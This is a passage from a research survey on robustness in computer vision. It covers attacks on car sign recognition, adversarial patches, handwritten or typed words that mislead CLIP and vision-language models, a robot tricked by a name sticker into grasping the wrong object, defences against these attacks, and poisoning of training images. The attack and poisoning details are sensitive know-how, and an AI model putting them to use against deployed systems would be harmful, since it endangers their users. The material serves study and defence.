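Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks, mainly ones that hide a sign from the detector, on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when a pattern computed on one academic network was tried on another. In the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source network had no effect. The other two worked reliably, for an overall success rate of 6.67%.

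One likely reason is that the cars store a detected sign's type and location until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when detection is possible. If a pattern hid the sign in 90% of frames and the frames were independent, it would hide the sign in all of 20 frames only 12% of the time. The real figure would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike. Storing signs helps attacks that make a false sign appear, because they need to succeed only once. Under the same assumption, an attack with a 10% chance per frame would succeed at least once in 20 frames 88% of the time.

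Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory. Some attacks that succeeded about 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measure fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network. The team's road tests show that an error rate for single pictures is a poor guide to how a whole driving system performs, though they do not directly repeat the 2017 experiment, which changed the sign's apparent meaning rather than hiding it.

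### Patches that people can describe

The toaster patch resembles no real toaster, so a person learns little about the network by looking at it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) computed patches with recognisable content. They adjusted the internal values of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, instead of the patch's pixels. BigGAN turns these values into shapes and textures that resemble real objects. The objective is again an average over pictures, positions and transformations, but it also penalises fine grain, an artificial look and any resemblance to the target class.

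One such patch, designed to make a ResNet-50 mistake bees for flies, contained coloured circles, which suggested that the network associated them with flies. To test this, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%, so the error did not require a computed pattern. But this was a single picture, and the network was unsure about it even before the change. Pasting in objects without circles would show whether the circles were responsible.

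Casper and colleagues also compared seven ways of making patches that covered a sixteenth of the picture. Brown and colleagues' method raised the network's confidence in the target class the least. But the comparison included only patches that the network did not assign to the target class when they were shown alone, so it left out patterns that, like the toaster patch, may work by exaggerating the target's own features. Photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch size, gave that class an average probability of only 0.24%.

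### Why a written word can outweigh the object

Misleading words are another kind of content that people can describe, and they need no optimisation. A note with the word "taxi" beside a clock can make a CLIP model classify the picture as a taxi.

Training on 400 million captioned pictures from the web moved CLIP's vectors for each picture and its caption closer together. Photographs of shops, books and products often contain words from their captions, so reading those words is an efficient way to match pictures with captions. As a result, the word "taxi" in a picture can move the picture's vector in much the same direction as an actual taxi would.

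Suppose the picture's vector is a·c + b·t, where c and t are the vectors for "clock" and "taxi", which have length 1 and are at right angles. Its cosine similarity is a/√(a² + b²) to "clock" and b/√(a² + b²) to "taxi". The model chooses the written word, "taxi", whenever b is larger than a, however clearly the clock is visible. The original CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so a lead of only 0.02 over "clock" gives "taxi" a probability of 88% when these are the only two labels.

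In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the written word through CLIP's vision transformers. After each layer, they trained two linear classifiers on the summary vector, one to predict the object and the other to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, then rose steeply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end.

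Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute separate attention weights. Hufe and colleagues measured what share of each head's attention to the image went to patches with writing. In the ViT-B model, a few heads had unusually high shares, all in the second half of the network. Making such heads attend less to the image patches reduced the effect of the misleading words, and making them attend more increased it. This is good evidence that these heads carry the word into the summary vector and do not merely respond to it.

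### Handwritten and typed words

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured the effect of misleading words with 1,162 photographs taken by nine people. Each shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or phrase. The set covers 660 different objects and 206 words or phrases. Each photograph also has a clean version, with the writing painted over in the note's colour, and a third version, with the same text typed onto the note digitally. The model must choose between the object and the written text, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

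Across 99 CLIP-type models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and typed words by 36. The table shows two of these models and six VLMs.

| Model | Clean | Handwritten word | Typed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 from OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
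| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones in tests. This holds for CLIP-type models, except that typed words overstate the damage from handwriting. Among the models with over 90% clean accuracy, typed words caused errors on about 95% of the photographs where handwriting did, and on many others. For the VLMs, the total damage was similar, but typed words caused errors on only about 62% of the photographs where handwriting did. A test with typed words can therefore estimate a VLM's overall error rate, but it does not reliably predict which pictures will fail.

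Accuracy depended heavily on training data. Ten versions of the same CLIP-type transformer, each trained on a different collection, classified between 68.4% and 91.8% of the handwritten pictures correctly. Training on one unfiltered collection gave 88.7%, but this fell to 71.2% when the collection was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP to keep pictures that CLIP matched well with their captions. Such a filter probably favours pictures that contain words from their captions, which fits the explanation above. But models that are worse at reading are also less easily misled by written words, so a high score does not always indicate better object recognition.

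Larger notes caused more errors. Models with smaller image patches also made more errors in most comparisons, perhaps because small patches preserve more of the writing. The size of a CLIP-type model made no clear difference.

In VLMs, the language model can make up for a vulnerable image network. Both LLaVA models in the table use the OpenAI network from the first row, yet the larger one classified 84.9% of the handwritten pictures correctly, so that network's output must still contain enough information to identify the object. Larger models are not always more accurate, however. Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71.0%.

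### The wrong object in a robot's gripper

A wrong label does more harm when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. When they placed a sticker with the requested object's name in the scene, the robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 attempts (67.8%).

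In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot took the sticker itself. In the other three, it took a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker. The robot had cropped the picture to the knife, but the word was still visible in the background, and CLIP scored the whole crop.

CLIP scored the similarity between the robot's instruction and what it saw at 0.17 to 0.25 for ordinary wrong objects and 0.28 to 0.30 for the right object. The robot accepted anything above 0.28. A sticker with the object's name could score as high as the object itself, so raising this threshold would have excluded both. The robot also stored the label in a map of the home and acted on it later without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose that robots confirm a label from several directions and classify the object again just before grasping it.

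The success rate applies to a narrow set of conditions. Of 1,199 attempts without the sticker, the researchers used only 59 for the test: 10 in which the robot completed the task and 49 in which it failed only at the final placement. The robot's standard software was not vulnerable to written words. The researchers had added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on it. The experiment shows how a misread word can affect a robot's later decisions, but not how often this would happen in real homes.

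### Switching off the heads that carry text

Dyslexify, a method by Hufe and colleagues, works inside the image network to remove the effect of writing in a picture. It ranks the attention heads by how much of their attention goes to written areas, then tries switching them off one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. A head stays off if switching it off improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. The process stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures has fallen by one percentage point, or when too many heads in a row bring no improvement. The method needs no retraining and switches off at most 10.1% of the heads.

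On a set of ImageNet pictures with added words, accuracy rose by up to 22.06 points, while accuracy on pictures of the same classes without added words fell by less than one point. Among the other ordinary image collections, accuracy fell most on photographs of aircraft, by 1.74 points.

The main drawback is that the model largely loses its ability to read text, which rules the method out for documents, shop signs or labels. The method also requires access to the network's weights. It blocks only what the heads add to the summary vector, so the vectors for individual image patches still contain information about the writing. Many VLMs pass these patch vectors to the language model, so the method may protect these VLMs less than it protects CLIP.

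### Replacing text that is irrelevant to the question

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edit the picture rather than the model. They first tested which property of misleading text causes errors, using 600 pictures and two VLMs, and found that it is mainly the meaning of the words. With the text unaltered, the models answered 57.1% of the questions correctly on average. Changing the text's appearance, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised this to only 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% for clean pictures.

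QuISE asks the VLM which text in the picture could influence its answer. It then makes two copies of the picture, replacing that text in each with different words that are irrelevant to both the question and the scene. If the VLM gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE adopts it. Otherwise, it keeps the answer for the original picture. For the clock with the note "taxi", the note might read "theory" in one copy and "method" in the other. Asked what the object is, the model would answer "clock" both times, and QuISE would correct the error. If the question were what the note says, the two answers would differ, so QuISE would keep the original one.

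The next table gives accuracy before and after this procedure. SCAM here means the handwritten version. A VLM wrote the misleading text in the second set. The last column covers all 8,558 attacked pictures, more than half of them from the second set.

| Model | SCAM | Text written by a VLM | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% → 98.6% | 17.1% → 63.7% | 46.8% → 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% → 98.7% | 11.3% → 54.2% | 43.8% → 73.3% |
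| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% → 95.6% | 4.5% → 39.2% | 33.2% → 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% → 99.7% | 54.8% → 76.7% | 72.7% → 85.8% |

The sticky notes in SCAM almost never misled GPT-4.1-mini, but it gave wrong answers to almost half of the questions with text written by a VLM. A model that scores well on SCAM may therefore still be misled by other text.

QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors caused by the attacks, depending on the model. It also introduced errors in 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been correct despite the attacks. Telling the model to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors. QuISE introduced no errors on ordinary recognition tasks that required no reading.

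With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score on questions about text in clean pictures, so comparing two copies does not always preserve the correct answer. With a single edited copy and no comparison, it kept about 40%. QuISE also takes more computation, since the VLM must find the text, assess the replacements and answer the question for both copies as well as the original.

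QuISE can only replace text that the VLM detects, which may differ from what a person sees. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) overlaid words in sharp outline on other words in soft shading and asked six recent commercial VLMs to transcribe them. People read the shaded words correctly in 96.3% of the pictures, but no model did so in more than 1%. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared, and the models transcribed the shaded words correctly in at least 93.7% of them. A system that searches for text at one resolution and answers at another could therefore miss words that later influence its answer.

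## Whether protection against one kind of contamination carries over to others

Dyslexify and QuISE protect a model against misleading words but not against sensor noise or a hedge in front of a car. Developers can rarely predict which contamination will affect a camera's images, so a protection is much more useful if it also works on kinds it was not built for. Some protections partly do this, but they can also damage the model's existing abilities.

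### Training on noisy pictures

The simplest protection is to add noise to the training pictures and keep their labels. The network then has to find features that predict the label despite the noise. With J as the loss, x a training picture and y its label, training looks for the weights that minimise

average of J(clip(x + n), y), where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Earlier attempts to train networks on noisy pictures had mostly disappointed, because the networks adapted to the noise and gained little on other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that the results depend on how the training is done. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half the pictures in each batch. A standard deviation of about 0.5 worked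 best, which is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, the benchmark of 15 corruption types. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Three of the 15 corruption types are noise, so part of the gain comes from training on a kind of corruption that is also in the test. Without those three, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so the protection carried over to corruptions the network had not trained on. Training with speckle noise, which is proportional to a pixel's brightness and is not among the 15 types, gave 46.4% on the full benchmark. Training with a mix of the five noise levels that ImageNet-C uses gave 49.2% on the full benchmark but only 45.2% without the noise types, so matching the test noise more closely gave less protection against other corruptions.

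### Fine detail and coarse shading

A year earlier, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) had reported large losses in accuracy as well as gains. The table shows accuracy before and after noise training in both studies, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet, Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues |
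|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 27% → 59% | 43% → 68% | 68% → 92% |
| Frosted glass | 27% → 38% | 42% → 52% | 57% → 80% |
| Pixelation | 45% → 55% | 58% → 62% | 73% → 90% |
| JPEG | 53% → 62% | 66% → 70% | 80% → 91% |
| Brightness | 68% → 68% | 70% → 67% | 95% → 92% |
| Contrast | 39% → 39% | 44% → 36% | 82% → 57% |
| Fog | 46% → 44% | 57% → 47% | 90% → 72% |

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky getting lighter, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides fine detail first. A network that trains on noise learns to rely more on coarse shading, which fog and loss of contrast alter.

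The four-pixel cat example shows how training against noise can make a model more vulnerable to fog. Suppose the model has a brightness feature with four weights of 0.5 as well as its stripe feature, and that tabbies and plain cats differ by 0.45 in stripes and 0.90 in brightness. Noise of 0.2 per pixel gives both features a standard deviation of 0.2, so brightness separates the cats by 4.5 standard deviations and stripes by 2.25. Noise training therefore favours brightness. If fog then adds 0.2 to every pixel, the brightness feature rises by 0.40, while the stripe feature stays the same because its weights sum to zero.

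Yin and colleagues tested the explanation on real networks by adding waves of one frequency at a time to the images. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

To protect a network against fog, Yin and colleagues trained it on random noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can safely ignore fine detail but not coarse shading, which carries most of the information in a photograph.

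The two studies agree on which corruptions benefit and disagree on the price. Both used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, but Yin and colleagues added noise to every picture, while Rusak and colleagues left half of them clean. Clean pictures give the network a reason to keep its fine-detail features, which is probably why the second recipe lost only two points on fog. (The studies also differed in how they stored the corrupted test pictures.)

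### More varied practice

Training on many corruptions might reduce a network's weaknesses instead of just shifting them, as training on one can. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that its developers had tuned for accuracy on clean pictures. They removed its brightness and contrast operations because these would have overlapped with the test. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures still rose from 77% to 86%, and accuracy fell only on pixelated ones.

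They also trained networks on all corruptions except one and tested them on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 82% to 90% on contrast. It rose by less than a point on fog and fell by about a point on brightness. The gain on impulse noise is weaker evidence that protection carries over than its size suggests, because the training set still included two similar corruptions, shot noise and speckle noise.

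Training on more images also helps unevenly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), larger training sets reduced errors on drawings and other unusual renditions far more than errors on ImageNet-C, and the reduction for masks and pasted objects fell in between. The paper's explanation is that large datasets include artworks but seldom the kinds of noise and blur in ImageNet-C.

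### Erasing parts of the training pictures

Training on pictures with erased regions prepares a network for occlusion, just as training on noisy pictures prepares it for noise. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) alters randomly chosen training pictures by filling a rectangle of random area, height-to-width ratio and position with random values. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a rectangle with an area of 10% and a ratio of 2 is about 100 pixels high and 50 wide. The network can no longer rely on any single part of an object, such as a car's headlights, being visible.

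*Survey* (2021), a review of such methods, describes two related ones. Cutout erases a region of every image, and the region can extend past the image's edge. Hide and Seek replaces random cells of a grid with the dataset's average pixel value.

Gijzen and colleagues trained their car classifiers, described earlier, on images with grey masks, and their method painted real occluders grey before classification. Its success therefore doesn't show that training on plain masks would protect against vegetation or rubble that hasn't been painted over.

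Some evidence suggests that protection against adversarial patches carries over to occlusion. *IPG* (2025) reports that object detectors trained on pictures with computed adversarial patches resisted both these patches and general occlusion better. This makes sense because a patch also hides whatever is beneath it.

Training a model on noise seems to make it worse at recognising pictures that are partly covered. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, covered a random square of each test picture with a single shade of grey. An ordinary ResNet-50 made 63% as many errors as AlexNet. Rusak and colleagues had trained another ResNet-50 on noise from a generator that learns to produce the most harmful noise it can, and this model made 71% as many errors as AlexNet.

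### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst perturbation δ that an attack can find within the budget ε:

minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the program first holds the weights fixed and perturbs the pictures with PGD to raise the loss. It then holds the perturbed pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses ten attack steps per picture and estimates that this takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

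A variant called TRADES keeps the clean picture in the loss:

J(x, y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The TRADES training loss has two terms. The first rewards a correct answer on the clean picture, and the second, weighted by β, penalises any change in the class probabilities under attack. A larger β makes predictions more stable but lowers clean accuracy. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compared 1,440 training configurations, all trained against L-infinity changes and tested on both these and several other kinds. TRADES did better overall than plain adversarial training.

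Rusak and colleagues compared an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with their noise-trained one. The attacks were very weak, with an L-infinity budget of a quarter of a brightness step.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity attack, 0.001 | L2 attack, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 18.1% | 41.1% |
| With Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 28.1% | 49.0% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.5% | 58.1% |

Training on noise made models slightly more robust to computed perturbations without lowering their accuracy on clean pictures. This fits Ford and colleagues' relation, in which a lower error rate under noise means a greater distance to the nearest misclassified image. Adversarial training helped far more but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about 15 points.

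On ImageNet-C, the adversarially trained network averaged 29.1% accuracy, compared with 39.2% for the ordinary one. This drop is smaller than the drop on clean pictures, but the effect varied widely between corruptions. Accuracy rose from 45% to 53% on pixelated pictures, but fell from 46% to 6% on pictures with fog and from 39% to 8% on pictures with altered contrast. Yin and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern on CIFAR-10, where average accuracy over all corruptions rose from 77% to 81%.

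Training against several kinds of attack at once doesn't remove such conflicts. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training on Gabor patterns, which look like small patches of stripes, also improved protection against several other families of attack. Training on JPEG-type distortions reduced protection against the other attacks the most.

### Twenty changed pixels

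The strictest recent test of transfer is in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the 2026 study of few-pixel attacks. Its search method, GRS, could change 20 pixels per picture when attacking CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds of adversarial training.

| The network trained against | Networks | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to every pixel (L-infinity) | 5 | 3.1–8.5% |
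| Changes of limited Euclidean size (L2) | 4 | 6.4–11.8% |
| Few-pixel changes, plain adversarial training | 1 | 34.8% |
| Few-pixel changes, TRADES | 1 | 58.0% |

An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.1% with ten changed pixels, so the first two groups gained only a little protection. Training with a small L-infinity budget never includes examples in which a pixel changes from black to white.

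Protection against small changes to every pixel can even conflict with protection against large changes to a few. Suppose two linear models both have a margin of 0.30. The first relies on one pixel of value 0.8 with a weight of 0.5, and the second on 16 pixels with weights of size 0.125. Changing every pixel by up to 0.2, an L-infinity change, can lower the first margin by 0.10 and the second by 0.40, so only the second model errs. Blacking out the first model's pixel lowers its margin by 0.40, so it errs, but changing any single pixel lowers the second model's margin by at most 0.125. Training against small changes therefore favours the first model, while training against few-pixel changes favours the second. Rusak and colleagues cite a proof by Tramèr and Boneh that, for one simple task, robustness to L-infinity changes does not transfer to L1 changes, where the total change across all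 pixels is limited.

Even within the few-pixel budget, protection carried over only partly from one attack to another. The last two networks had trained against sPGD, the gradient method described earlier, with 120 changed pixels. When sPGD changed only 20, their accuracy was at least 75.0% and 80.5%. Sparse-RS, which ignores the gradient, reduced it to 35.2% and 61.4%, and all the main attacks combined reduced it to 31.9% and 56.3%. The pixels that the gradient ranked as most promising tended to be poor choices on these networks, which had apparently learned in part to mislead the attack they trained with. Their remaining robustness is still several times that of the other networks.

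Results on ImageNet are similar for ResNet-50. With 50 changed pixels, the ordinary network kept 3.3%, and two versions trained against L-infinity changes kept 7.7% and 6.7%. XCiT, a transformer with such training, kept 26.4%, but without an ordinarily trained XCiT for comparison, it is unclear whether the training or the architecture explains the higher figure.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

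All the robust accuracies above could fall when somebody invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. A program makes many copies of a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, runs the network on each and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the picture to change the vote. If the winning class gets a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean size below

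R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. This is the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with 1 − p as the error rate. A perturbation of size r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The winning class loses most votes if its boundary is flat and at right angles to the move, and in that case its share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Any other boundary costs it fewer votes, so the share stays above one half as long as r is below R.

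With σ = 0.5, a share p of 90% guarantees a radius of 0.64, and 99% guarantees 1.16. The program can only estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit. If 100 copies all get the same class and the accepted risk of error is 0.1%, that limit is 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all get the same class, the radius is 1.9, but the network must run 100,000 times for one picture.

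The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) exploits this by searching for altered pictures that a smoothed network misclassifies. It measures an attack's strength by the radius within which the wrong answer is certified.

The guarantee also covers only small changes. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures as correctly classified under any perturbation with a Euclidean size below 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a picture, a perturbation of that size changes each value by 0.0013, a third of a brightness step. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1.73, so even a single-pixel attack can fall outside the guarantee, and a sticker or a passing truck is far outside it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing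 with other noise distributions, which can certify regions of other shapes.

A smoothed network has no guaranteed performance outside its radius. The vote works only if the network classifies noisy pictures well, which usually requires training on noise, so smoothed networks may share the weakness in fog seen in other noise-trained networks.

### When a benchmark counts one skill several times

An average over many corruptions sounds like a measure of general robustness, but it depends on which corruptions are in the list. Two corruptions overlap if practice on one also helps with the other. To measure this, Laugros and colleagues train one network on corruption 1, one on corruption 2 and one on clean pictures only. They define robustness as corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. If Gᵢⱼ is the gain in robustness to corruption i from training on corruption j, the overlap is

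max(0, ½ · (G₁₂/G₁₁ + G₂₁/G₂₂))

If training on noise gives a model 60% of the improvement on blur that training on blur would give, and training on blur gives it 20% of the possible improvement on noise, the overlap is the average, 0.4. Identical corruptions have an overlap of 1. Negative values count as 0, so the score cannot distinguish unrelated corruptions from those where training on one worsens performance on the other, as with noise and fog.

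In ImageNet-C, the noise types overlap strongly with one another, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlap considerably. Laugros and colleagues split the corruptions into the eight that contributed most to the overlap and the remaining seven. With errors measured relative to AlexNet's, a network trained on generated noise improved by 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second.

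In Rusak and colleagues' results, noise training with σ = 0.5 raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions by about 10 points. The three noise types account for 61% of that improvement. If the benchmark had left out shot and impulse noise but kept Gaussian noise, the same network would have gained about 7 points.

The way errors are averaged can reverse a result. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures by almost four percentage points but worsened the mean corruption error from 100% to 108%. This measure divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the ordinary network's and averages the ratios. An increase from 10% to 27% in fog, a ratio of 2.7, therefore affects it more than a decrease from 43% to 20% on glass blur, a ratio of about 0.5, even though the decrease is larger in percentage points.

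A benchmark can also fail to test some kinds of robustness. Neither the grey square nor a plain border around the picture overlapped with any of the 15 corruptions. Wang and colleagues also used a set of dissimilar-looking corruptions, which can fill some of these gaps. But appearance is an unreliable guide to overlap, since noise training helps with both Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, which look little alike.

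Most benchmarks apply one contamination at a time. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), a ResNet-50 classified 60.85% of pictures correctly with an adversarial patch and 12.49% with a patch and impulse noise. The paper concludes that testing patches alone understates the danger. But the noise may have caused much of the drop by itself. When Rusak and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on impulse noise alone, its accuracy averaged 24%.

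### Protections and contaminations compared

In the table, arrows point from an ordinary network to a protected one, and percentages are accuracies unless marked otherwise. A cell is empty if there is no test result to report for that combination.

| Protection | Random noise | Fog | Small changes to every pixel | 20 changed pixels, CIFAR-10 | Hidden regions | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
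| Noise training | ImageNet 27% → 58% | ImageNet 46% → 44%, CIFAR-10 90% → 72% | 18% → 28% | | Errors relative to AlexNet 63% → 71% | |
| Erasing regions | | | | | Better, combined with grey painting | |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | ImageNet 27% → 17%, CIFAR-10 (shot noise) 68% → 83% | ImageNet 46% → 6%, CIFAR-10 90% → 73% | 18% → 59% | At most 0.1% → 3.1–8.5% | | |
| Adversarial training, few pixels | | | | At most 0.1% → 34.8% and 58.0% | | |
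| Adversarial training, patches | | | | | Better | Better |
| Randomised smoothing | | | 49% certified for L2 below 0.5 | | | |

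## What a network learns from contaminated training images

Training on noisy images protects a network because the added noise is unrelated to the labels. If the noise differs systematically from class to class, the same amount of it can ruin the network, which then learns to recognise the noise instead of the objects.

### A faint pattern on every cat

Suppose a training set of cats and dogs has the format of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per picture, and someone adds the same pattern of random signs to every cat picture. The pattern moves each value up or down by 8/255, or about 0.03, which people can hardly see. A linear feature can detect it by multiplying each value by the pattern's sign at that position, adding up the products and dividing the sum by √3,072. The pattern raises this feature by 0.031 × √3,072, or 1.74. The cat itself contributes little, because random signs don't match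 any real shape. If each value varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 0.25, the feature's standard deviation is also roughly 0.25. The two classes are then 7 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them misclassifies about 1 training picture in 4,000.

If the same pattern is added to training pictures of cats but not dogs, the network tends to learn the pattern, because hardly any feature of real cats and dogs separates them as well. Clean test pictures don't contain the pattern, so a network that relies on it classifies every cat as a dog. If each training picture gets its own random pattern instead, no single set of weights matches them all, and the network still has to learn what cats look like.

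Experiments with ten classes show the same contrast. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, added random noise of up to 8/255 to the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test pictures fell only from 94.56% to 90.52%. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, used noise of the same size but added the same random pattern to every picture in a class. This kept the network from learning much of use, but most of the damage came after about the 15th pass through the training set. Stopping there avoided much of it, so the network must have learned some real features before it began relying on the pattern.

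### Fingers as evidence for a plaster

Ordinary photographs contain spurious features that nobody planted. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it often accompanies the object without being part of it, as fingers do in pictures of sticking plasters.

To find spurious features, they took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose last features are easier for people to interpret than those of an ordinary network. For 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five features that contributed most to the class score. Five crowd workers per feature looked at the pictures with the strongest responses and judged whether the feature belonged to the object. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one. (The classes were mainly ones on which networks do especially well or especially badly,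 so these shares may not hold for the rest of ImageNet.)

Singla and Feizi then tested ordinary networks by adding Gaussian noise to the regions where these features respond. A standard ResNet-50 no longer recognized 27 of 65 pictures of plasters when the noise was on the fingers, and 14 of 65 pictures of butterflies when it was on the flowers. Averaged over the classes, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four standard networks about as much as noise on core regions did. Singla and Feizi tested only regions that an important feature responds to, and most of an ordinary background contains no such regions. This may explain why Moayeri and colleagues, as described earlier, found that noise on the object usually did more harm than noise on the background.

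### Why a network learns a background that predicts nothing

So far, the network has learned whatever predicts the label. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper gave feature contamination its newest meaning, proved that a network can also learn features that predict nothing. In their model, a picture is a sum of features,

x = y · (z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + …) + (u₁b₁ + u₂b₂ + …)

where the label y is +1 or −1. The core features c change sign with the label. The background features b do not, and their strengths u are independent of it. During training, all the strengths z and u lie between 0 and 1. In the shifted test pictures, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0, while the core features stay as they were.

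The network has one layer of neurons, each with a weight vector w, and adds up their responses:

h(x) = a₁ · ReLU(w₁·x) + a₂ · ReLU(w₂·x) + …

The output weights a are small positive or negative numbers that stay fixed. Training lowers the hinge loss, max(1 − y · h(x), 0), which is zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. While the loss is above zero, each training picture on which a neuron fires changes its weights by

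η · a · y · x

where η is the step size. (This leaves out weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and doesn't prevent the effect.) A neuron with a positive output weight therefore adds pictures of class +1 to its weights and subtracts pictures of class −1.

At first the neuron fires about equally often for both classes. The background is the same on average in both, so adding and subtracting pictures cancels it out. The core features do not cancel, because subtracting a picture in which they are negative strengthens them as much as adding one in which they are positive. The neuron therefore starts to fire mostly for class +1. It then has hardly any pictures to subtract, so the background of the pictures it adds builds up in its weights.

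If a neuron learns a weight of 1 for each of two core features and one background feature, and every feature has a strength of 0.5, its response to class +1 is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. For class −1, the core features change sign and the sum is −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero. If the background feature changes to −0.5, the response to class +1 drops to 0.5, although the object is just as visible. With an output weight of 1, the loss rises from 0 to 0.5. If the core features were weak enough, the neuron wouldn't fire at all.

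This explains how a feature can be useless for the prediction and still do harm. The background does no damage while it stays as it was in training, but it does when it changes. The mechanism also requires the background to have a nonzero average in training, since a background that was positive and negative equally often would push the weights in both directions.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, after enough training, such a network has almost no loss on pictures like those it was trained on but a substantial loss on shifted ones. This doesn't establish what share of its answers are wrong, because the loss is already high when the score is near zero. They also proved that a network without ReLU avoids the problem, because its neurons respond to both classes and the background's effects keep cancelling out.

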